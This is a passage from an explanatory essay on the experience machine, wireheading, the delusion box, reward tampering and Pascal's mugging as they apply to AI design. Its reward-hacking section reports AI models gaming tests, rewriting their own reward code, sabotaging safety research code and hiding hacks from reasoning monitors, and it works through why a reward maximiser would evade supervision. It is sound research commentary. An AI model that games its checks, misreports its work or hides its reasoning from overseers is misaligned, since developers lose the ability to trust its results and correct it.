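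Gauthier could avoid this by counting an act as rational only if having the disposition is in the agent's interests at the time of acting. But then he would lose the conclusion he wanted. As Parfit points out, Gauthier shows at most that being trustworthy is in our interests while we are *negotiating* agreements. When the time comes to keep one, it may be better to lose the disposition just long enough to break the promise. In the desert case, for example, being trustworthy helps the traveller at the roadside, but by the time he reaches the cash machine, it can only cost him money.

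### Acts as side effects

Gauthier had also tried to explain away the armed robbery, arguing that the drugged man's crazy behaviour convinces the robber that threats are useless, so the behaviour is good for the man and therefore rational on any view. Parfit replied by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts that follow have no good effects. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts still come from a disposition that is best for him to have at that moment, so Gauthier has to class them as rational. Parfit found this very hard to believe, and most readers will probably agree.

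Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, we can't consistently condemn the acts that the policy requires. Parfit answered that the policy does not require the acts. The intention to retaliate deters an enemy, and the disposition to keep an agreement gets a promiser into it. The acts that follow are unwelcome side effects. One can agree that it is better to arrange things so that these acts will happen, and still consider them irrational. Parfit's answer resembles Lewis's claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and Lewis had made a similar objection to Gauthier about deterrence.

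Gauthier also complained that, on the self-interest theory, being rational could be a curse. Parfit thought any good theory should allow for this. If a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only when the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be in our interests but still false.

Greene doubted that rationality could be such a liability. He argues that rational people should follow the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning, before anyone made a prediction about them, and presents this as completing Gauthier's project. In the desert, that plan is to accept the lift and pay, so on Greene's view the traveller should pay. His view is close to the updateless theories on LessWrong, though he reached it from the academic debate about Gauthier.

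The alignment position avoids some of Gauthier's problems. Under functional decision theory, for example, an act can be irrational even if it comes from a useful disposition. In Parfit's amended robbery, the robber reacts to seeing the drug, and nothing he does depends on whether the man later burns his manuscripts. A functional decision theorist can therefore agree with Parfit that burning them is irrational. In the desert, however, the driver's decision depends on whether he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay, so the theory implies that paying is rational.

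The coconut is harder for the theory to avoid. As with blackmail, the theory recommends refusing if lapses like the bomber's are rare enough. The agent refuses even though it knows it is about to die, much as it takes the box with the bomb in MacAskill's case.

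## The experience machine and AI systems that seize their own reward

Five years after his essay on Newcomb's problem, Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, in *The Experience Machine* (1974), a short passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Some writers on AI use the machine to argue that nobody should tell an AI to maximise human pleasure, which is close to Nozick's own point. Others predict that an AI built to maximise reward would plug itself into something similar, although Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in.

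### Nozick's case

In the experience machine thought experiment, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain while you float in a tank, so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and come out briefly to choose the next two years. In the tank, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

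Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. We want to do things, such as write a novel, and not just feel as though we had done them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, the machine limits us to a world made by people and cuts off contact with any deeper reality.

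Nozick then imagined machines that would meet some of these objections. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. He was sure that people would not use it and then plug into the experience machine, so he concluded that something must matter besides our experiences and what we are like. A result machine would produce in the world any result that you would have produced. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live our lives for us. He suggested, without developing the idea, that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

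Nozick's experience machine passage follows a discussion of animals, and its last sentence returns to them. He had been asking whether it is enough to weigh an animal's pleasures and pains against other gains, while treating people as having rights that such gains can't override. That view is plausible if only felt experience matters in an animal's life. Nozick argued that something else matters in human lives, and that until we know what it is, and know that animals lack it, we can't claim that only their feelings limit what we may do to them. The passage therefore targets the claim that only how a life feels from the inside matters. Most later writers attack the same claim but leave out the animals.

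Nozick himself left them out when he restated the case in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he argued against the view that happiness is the only important thing in life. In this version, you enter the machine permanently, and friendly beings from another galaxy run it. Nozick set aside comparisons with a life of torture, because his question was whether a life in the machine would be the best possible. He also added an example without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfaction in which critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, even if he never finds out. Nozick thought that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important.

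### Testing whether people refuse

Philosophers came to regard the case as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a list of 28 scholars who thought the case refuted hedonism. Nozick assumed his readers would refuse to plug in, and surveys later tested this.

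Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's starting point in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that, because of a mistake, they had spent their whole lives plugged into an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to return to reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. On this explanation, people refuse Nozick's offer because they already live in reality, not because they value it.

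Each version had only 24 students, according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), so the 13% was three people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that figure without mentioning the prison, which makes the result look much more dramatic than it was.

Dan Weijers ran larger surveys for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of 79 people who read Nozick's 1974 version, 84% refused to plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the stipulations, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Weijers then wrote a version about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% of 82 people chose the machine when asked what would be best for Boris.

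De Brigard's explanation accounts for only part of the difference between the two versions. According to Weijers's slides, support for the machine rose by 16 percentage points when he removed irrelevant features from Nozick's story, by 12 when people chose for a stranger, and by another 12 when he neutralised the status quo.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) found a more basic problem. Boris would have a far more enjoyable life in the machine, so people who choose it for him may still value reality but think the extra pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this reading, since far more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland therefore made Boris's two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

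Rowland's survey had no option for saying that the two lives are equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a severe flaw. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People with no preference would also have split about evenly between the boxes. This is a good reply, but the survey still can't show how much people value reality. Choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it to be safe.

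| Survey | Starting point | People | Prefer reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's wording | Reality | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard, real life unknown | Machine | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard, real life in prison | Machine | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard, real life in Monaco | Machine | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris happier in the machine | Half and half | 82 | 45% |
| Rowland, Boris equally happy | Half and half | 81 | 90% |
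| Weijers 2018, cleaned-up Nozick | Reality | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers 2018, family and friends already in machines | Reality | 101 | 32% |

The last two rows suggest that much of what people value in reality is other people. Most would enter a machine if everyone they love had already gone into separate ones, even though they would meet only simulations there. The type of device also matters. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) found that 29% would accept the machine, while 53% would take a pill that provided pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel about the world but not how they perceive it.

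Philosophers do not seem to be much better than other people at taking the experience machine thought experiment as stipulated. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr tested philosophers on several versions of it and found that they were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople showed signs of ignoring the stipulations or adding to them.

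The surveys refute the assumption that nearly everybody would refuse. They give much weaker support to the target claim, which is false if contact with reality has any value of its own. Someone could give up reality for an enormous gain in pleasure and still consistently reject that claim. Stevenson (2018) similarly argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that philosophers have misunderstood what answers to these cases are about. De Brigard still disagrees, and titled a 2025 chapter on the subject *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

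### Telling an AI to maximise pleasure

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky rejected the view that only pleasure matters, which would give a simple answer to what a very powerful AI should do. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. He thought the full value of a discovery required both a real discovery and someone who enjoys it.

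Yudkowsky does not name Nozick, but he reaches the same conclusion for a similar reason. He would not enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that he had done so. He also raises a concern about power that Nozick's case does not. If an agent could make everyone happy by adjusting their futures without their knowledge, he would think less of the result because people had not achieved it by their own efforts.

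The discovery pill is a weaker example than the simulated world. It produces a feeling but not necessarily a false belief, so it resembles the pill that about half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents would take. Yudkowsky was describing his own values, so his argument didn't depend on most people agreeing, but designers who want to know what people in general value can't assume everyone shares his reaction.

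Luke Muehlhauser cited Nozick's experience machine in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), before becoming director of the Singularity Institute later that year. He was answering people who thought they could make a superintelligent AI safe by programming it to maximise pleasure. In his variation, scientists hook your brain up to a machine that gives you "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for an abnormally long life, then launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. Most people tell him they would decline.

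Muehlhauser's change to the thought experiment makes the machine easier to refuse. Nozick's machine can give you a life of struggle, friendship, achievement and uncertainty that lacks only reality. Because Muehlhauser's gives you one sensation forever, you could turn it down for lack of variety, even if you thought that only experiences matter. His case therefore counts against the view that pleasure is all we want, while Nozick's also counts against the view that we want only a rich and varied inner life. A commenter on the post made much the same point, saying that he would accept a simulated world as good as the one in *The Matrix*.

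The easier case is enough for Muehlhauser's purpose, because his opponents proposed to maximise only pleasure. But a designer could respond by telling the AI to maximise varied and satisfying experiences instead. Of the two machines, only Nozick's is an objection to that plan.

Because we can be wrong about our own desires, Muehlhauser supplemented the verdict on the experience machine with research indicating that the brain handles wanting and liking through separate but overlapping pathways. Parkinson's patients, who have lost many of the neurons that produce dopamine, still enjoy chocolate milk as much as before. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no sign of enjoying it more. Rats deprived of salt for the first time want very salty food, although they have never found it pleasant.

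These findings are good evidence that people and animals pursue things for reasons other than the pleasure they expect. To conclude that an AI should not maximise pleasure, one must also assume that it should give people what they want. One commenter wrote out the argument for maximising pleasure with this assumption as a premise, agreed that the argument failed, and asked who was making it. A hedonist can reject this assumption by saying that people often want things that do them no good. Nozick avoided the problem in 1989 by denying that "getting whatever you desire" is the standard. His alternative is harder to implement, because an engineer would have to specify which kinds of contact with reality are valuable and how valuable each one is.

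### From the rats' lever to the delusion box

The prediction that an AI would plug itself in has a separate origin in neuroscience. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into the septal area of their brains. Science fiction writers later imagined people doing the same and called them wireheads. "Wireheading" now covers any case in which an animal, person or machine gets reward or pleasure by acting on its source directly, without doing what the reward was meant to track.

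Nozick asks his readers to choose between a simulated life and a real one, but the rats faced no such choice. The experiment shows only that an animal can come to work for a signal that normally accompanies food or sex, even when it gets nothing but the signal. Because an animal can want something without liking it, the rats may not have enjoyed the current.

In AI, the idea took mathematical form in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward, so its users could not use that channel to train it.

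Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked this out more fully in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. With each action, the agent sends the box a short program that turns the world's output into what the agent observes. The initial program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

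An agent that maximises reward would use a box that let it program its own inputs, because its reward is one of those inputs and it could set the reward to the maximum. An agent with a goal would also use the box if its goal depends only on what it observes, since it could make itself observe success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would feed itself regular inputs that are easy to predict. But an agent that tries to learn as much as it can about its environment would have no reason to use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself.

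For the reward maximiser, they calculated how sure it needs to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward it expects from working honestly if there is a box. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

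P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.8, it needs to be about 83% sure. If honest work earns nothing, 50% is enough.

Ring and Orseau compared the reward maximiser to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. That difference matters when something can damage the agent. In a further version, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the reward maximiser behaves like an agent whose only purpose is to survive, because once its reward is secured, all it can lose is the ability to keep collecting it. These results concern idealised agents and don't establish that any trained system will behave the same way.

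### An example over ten steps

Suppose a robot cleans rooms for ten steps, and a counter on the wall awards it 0.8 a step for honest cleaning. The robot can instead jam the counter so that it awards 1.0 a step whatever happens in the rooms. The reward for each plan is:

Clean: 10 × 0.8 = 8

Jam the counter: 10 × 1.0 = 10

A robot that maximises reward jams the counter. Now suppose that the robot's goal is clean rooms, and that it judges every possible future by that goal. Honest cleaning still scores 0.8 a step. With the counter jammed, the robot does no cleaning, so that future scores zero:

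Clean: 10 × 0.8 = 8

Jam the counter: 10 × 0 = 0

This robot refuses. It can foresee that the counter would display 1.0, but the display is not what it cares about.

Tampering usually takes some effort, and a longer future makes the effort more worthwhile. If the robot needs k steps to reach the counter, earns nothing on the way and has T steps in all, jamming the counter pays when

T − k > 0.8 × T

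or when k is less than a fifth of T. With ten steps, the reward maximiser tampers only if it can reach the counter in fewer than two. With a thousand, it would spend up to 199 steps getting there. The risk of discovery also affects the choice. If staff would catch the robot immediately and leave it with no reward, it tampers over the ten steps only when the chance of this is below 20%. A reward maximiser therefore has a reason to work honestly under good supervision, and also a reason to escape supervision.

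Nozick's readers are like the robot that wants clean rooms. They judge the tank by the values they have now, not by how satisfied they will feel inside it. Nozick argued that if only experiences mattered to us, we would plug in, and since we wouldn't, something else must matter. Something like the claim he rejected is true of the reward-maximising robot by stipulation, because nothing matters to it except a number it receives. The argument about AI uses a similar conditional to conclude that a system that cares only about reward *would* plug in. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern agents that care about different things, and the AI argument depends on whether real systems care only about reward.

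In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent should calculate how good an outcome is from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard points out that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

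His proposal requires the designer to define a clean room in terms of the robot's model, which is much harder than installing a counter. The robot will also resist some changes that its owners want. If they decide that it should cook instead, the robot will use its present goal to score that future at zero, just as it did with the jammed counter.

### Turner's objection

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training a system on reward does not produce something that wants reward. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the system's internal connections after it acts, so that the computations that led to a high reward become more likely to run again. This can happen without the system ever thinking about reward.

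In Turner's example, trainers reward a robot for putting away rubbish. Early in training, the robot doesn't know about the reward button, so training strengthens computations like "pick up the rubbish in front of me". By the time it is clever enough to discover the button, it may already care about putting away rubbish. It can then foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, so it leaves the button alone. Turner compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they know what it would do to them. The robot rejects the button for much the same reason that Nozick gives for rejecting the experience machine.

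Turner's argument applies to systems that acquire their goals through training. It does not affect the results about AIXI and the agent described by Ring and Orseau, because both choose actions by calculating future reward, which makes reward their target by definition. His argument does challenge treating a trained neural network as an approximation of either agent.

One reply to Turner is that training may favour systems that do think about reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that human raters make mistakes, so a system that works out what they will score highly will do better than one that simply tries to be helpful. If it also understands how its training works, the same skill will help it with every task. Turner can answer that training strengthens only the computations that actually occur, and that many different motives could produce equally good scores. Both arguments are plausible,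 but neither establishes how often training will produce each kind of system.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, is another reply, based on an experiment. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks with flawed scoring, starting with ones that rewarded flattery. They then gave it a task where it could see and edit the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. The experiment shows that rewarding small dishonesties can lead a model to tamper with its reward, even if it has never practised doing so. But a system that pursued only reward would have tampered at nearly every opportunity, and this one did so about once in 700.

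### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Wireheading is the extreme case, in which the system takes control of the score itself. Most recorded cases are less extreme, but some come close.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on several of its tasks. In one, o3 had to write a faster version of a program. It instead searched the memory of the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. o3 skipped the intended work and acted on the process that measures it, which is roughly what the robot with the counter does.

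Such a case fits the prediction that a reward maximiser would tamper, but it also fits Turner's account. If o3 had often earned reward in training by exploiting weak tests, training would have strengthened its habit of looking for weaknesses, and that habit could persist without any desire for reward. o3 was not being trained during METR's evaluation and had no reward to gain.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, does more to distinguish the two accounts. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tests, for example by making the program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. As it learned to cheat, the model also began to do worse things that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable,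 it cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The same reward had produced quite different systems, which supports Turner's claim that reward does not by itself determine what goals a system develops.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) addresses whether developers would notice. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning,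 the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

The result fits the prediction, since a reward maximiser would hide its hacks if mentioning them reduced its reward. But ordinary reinforcement would also produce this result, because a model that happened to hack without writing about it would avoid the penalty. Either way, a developer who penalises a model for writing about cheating may see fewer mentions of it and wrongly conclude that the model is cheating less.

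The newest models seem to cheat less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading only in rare cases during training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This counts against the idea that a more capable system will inevitably seize its reward, because these models are better than o3 at finding flaws in a test and apparently exploit them less often. But the Google run showed that detected cheating can fall more than actual cheating does.

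### Whether gaming a score is like plugging in

Nozick asked what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and he argued against the view that only how experiences feel matters. The prediction about AI concerns what a system will do. It requires no assumption that the system feels anything, since a program can maximise a number without enjoying it. Someone who is certain that no AI has experiences can accept everything Ring and Orseau proved, but would have to say that Nozick's question does not arise for their agents. Surveys of human volunteers are also irrelevant to the prediction. Even if 42% of people would enter the tank, that does not indicate what a trained network would do with access to its scoring code.

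The delusion box does resemble the tank in one way, since the agent's inputs no longer depend on the world. An agent that has programmed the box to display success is out of touch with its surroundings in much the way Nozick described, whether or not it has conscious experience.

Ordinary reward hacking does not involve deceiving the AI system. o3 could take the answer from the scoring code only because it represented its situation accurately. The test result misled the people relying on it, because it indicated a fast, working program that did not exist. They resemble the man in Nozick's 1989 example who is proud of his work because the critics pretend to admire it. Developers can at least look for signs of the cheating, but in Google's training run those signs became rarer while the hacking became more common.

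## Pascal's mugging from AI design problem to philosophical puzzle

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists. If he does, you gain an eternity in heaven, and if he doesn't, you lose only the time and effort you spent on worship. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this argument, known as Pascal's wager, works however unlikely God is to exist. A common objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Every way of life then has some chance of an infinite reward, and expected utility no longer favours worship.

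Pascal's mugging makes the reward finite but enormous.

### A threat that an AI could not laugh off

Yudkowsky described the case in *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. He claims, in effect, that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the machinery outside it.

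The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each extra arrow means repeating the operation before it:

3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high

There are not enough atoms in the observable universe to write out 3↑↑↑3 in full, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger.

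To weigh the threat, an AI also needs a probability for it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that used an approximation of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and sets its prior, the probability before any evidence, by the length of the shortest program that expresses it:

prior probability = 2^(−length in bits)

Each added bit halves the probability, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. The stranger's story needs a long program, because it has to specify a world outside ours, a vast computer and his connection to it. In a 2013 sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calculated that a story of more than 332 bits has a prior below about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is enough to dismiss a threat to 10¹⁰⁰ people (a googol). Dismissing a threat to a googolplex of people (10 to the power of a googol) would require a story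 of more than a googol bits. But "googolplex" takes hardly any more bits to specify than "googol". So if the stranger adds an arrow to his number, the number of people threatened grows enormously while his story becomes only slightly less probable.

Yudkowsky expected that he and his readers would laugh at the stranger, but he worried about a machine that decided by this calculation alone. A person who gets an absurd answer can suspect the method, but a computer chip doesn't check whether its instructions are reasonable. He wrote, "An AI *is* its code." If a philosopher tried the threat on such an AI as a joke, a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths could outweigh the fate of the Earth in its calculation.

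He was sure that he shouldn't pay but could not identify why, and he thought that formalising the reason might solve the problem. He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. But that would also favour the theory that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation to simulate than real galaxies.

### De Blanc's proof

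Peter de Blanc, a mathematician with whom Yudkowsky had discussed the problem in 2006, showed that the trouble does not depend on a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), an agent gives an input to an unknown environment and gets a number back. It assigns some probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, and these probabilities never fall below a computable minimum. The expected utility of an input is a sum over all these hypotheses:

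EU = p₁ × U₁ + p₂ × U₂ + p₃ × U₃ + ...

An infinite sum like this can settle on a finite value only if its terms shrink towards zero. De Blanc proved that they don't if the utility function is computable and unbounded. If you list all programs in order, the largest output among the first n keeps overtaking every computable function of n, while the minimum probabilities of the hypotheses shrink only at a computable rate. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility, positive or negative, of at least 1/p in size, where p is the hypothesis's minimum probability. Each of them adds a term of size at least p × 1/p = 1 to the sum. With a computable utility function, the sums converge if and only if the function is bounded.

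This is much worse than losing five dollars, because every untested option has an undefined expected utility and the agent cannot compare them. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to agents like AIXI that interact repeatedly with their environment. He suggested that bounding the utility function might be the simplest remedy. The proof applies to agents whose utility depends only on what they perceive, which he compared to caring about your perception of your friends instead of your friends. Ring and Orseau later predicted that some agents of this kind would use a delusion box. The proof does not cover a robot that cares about the rooms themselves, although de Blanc thought an extension might be possible.

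### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom brought the case into academic philosophy with *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, and credited the name to Yudkowsky in a footnote. The dialogue has no AI and no Solomonoff prior. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with more money the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal answers that he finds such a large promise much harder to believe.

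The mugger gets around this by saying he is a magician from the Seventh Dimension and asking instead how likely it is that he can and will keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal puts the probability at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

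Expected gain: (1 ÷ 10¹⁶) × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

Expected surplus: 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

| | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Bostrom, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to decide | An AI that follows its code | Pascal, a committed maximiser of expected utility |
| What the stranger says | He will kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid | He will give Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days if paid |
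| Source of the probability | The length of a program | Pascal's own estimate |

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's number was far too small, since he would give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. The objection is fair for the AI problem, where the stakes have to outgrow an exponential penalty, but weaker against Bostrom, whose mugger asks for the probability before choosing the prize. If Pascal had said 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² days.

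The change from a threat to an offer went almost unnoticed. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself was describing the stranger in his original version as someone who offered to save lives. But the change removes one reason to refuse: an agent known to give in to threats will receive more of them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* restored both the threat and the AI in 2020. Someone who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips unless a paperclip maximiser hands over some resources, and the AI might change its own utility function to make itself immune. This could help if muggers leave such agents alone, but not if the mugger would carry out his threat anyway.

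### Fanaticism and the cost of refusing

Most philosophers read Bostrom's dialogue as an argument against a view they now call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines this as the view that for any finite good v and any probability ε above zero, however tiny, there is some finite good V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. If value has no upper limit, this follows from expected utility, because one can always choose a V greater than v ÷ ε.

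Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly save one person from malaria. The second does research on building computers out of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, and your $2,000 would have a tiny chance of making it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that you should save the person from malaria, but he thinks that rejecting fanaticism has even worse consequences than accepting it.

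Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging is hard to reject. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability. Each exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years becomes 9.99 times as large. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guest essay on utilitarianism.net, adds that if you had stopped after ten exchanges, you would have had a more than 99% chance of ten billion years.

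Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory, their name for a fanatical one, recommends giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. A timid theory permits refusing to trade a prize for a larger but less probable one, no matter how much larger the new prize is or how little the probability falls. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. AI designers therefore can't avoid the problem just by replacing expected utility with a different rule.

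Timidity has counterintuitive consequences, although it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 people. An improved machine saves 10,000 people, but in 1% of the cases where it switches on, it saves only 999. The next one saves 100,000, or 998 in the same 1% of cases. Each machine looks clearly better than the last. The thousandth improvement has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. With these or similar numbers, anyone who accepts a timid theory has to rank that machine no higher than the original.

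Timid theories also make the value of an act depend on distant events. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might be almost worthless because many wonderful things happened long ago in other galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar argument about ancient Egypt, developing an objection of Parfit's. It seems absurd that someone choosing between charities today would first have to find out how well the Egyptians lived.

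### The cost of accepting

Accepting fanaticism has consequences beyond Pascal's mugging. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite good. So although the mugger told Pascal that his powers were finite, anyone who accepts the mugger's reasoning is also exposed to Pascal's wager. Some people accept this, including a commenter in the discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* who accepts the wager for moral choices.

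Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the argument from distant galaxies also has a problem. It relies on Separability, the principle that things you can't affect never change which of two options is better. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, and lottery W creates 2 happy lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either. By Separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

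Russell then connects the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. When W creates 4 lives, for example, one of the others creates 1 and the other 7, for a total of 8, the same as two copies of W. The totals are equal however the coins land, so the supposedly better pair is never better. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, Separability must be false. Russell found that restricted versions of the principle still support fanaticism, but he did not know whether fanaticism is true, and he thought all the consistent views were "very strange".

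More recent work has not resolved this. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns infinite expected values of different sizes, so a half chance of playing a lottery like W is worth half as much as playing it. This helps compare options whose ordinary expected values are infinite, but any chance of a truly infinite reward still beats every gamble with finite prizes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that fanaticism should guide your choices if you are unsure which view of risk is correct. As Beckstead and Thomas had already explained, if you weigh theories by expected utility, even a little credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless, because so much is at stake if it is true. But someone who doubts expected utility in such extreme cases has little reason to use it to choose between theories.

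Meanwhile, people still have to make decisions. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a 2025 LessWrong post, considers several points at which to stop acting on tiny probabilities, and suggests that we will need some limits in practice even if fanaticism is true. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) defends research into alternatives to quantum theory because its potential impact is very large. The argument would still hold if the paper's probabilities were a thousand times too high, provided that Pascal's mugging doesn't turn out to require scaling the estimates down.

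### Limits on value and probability

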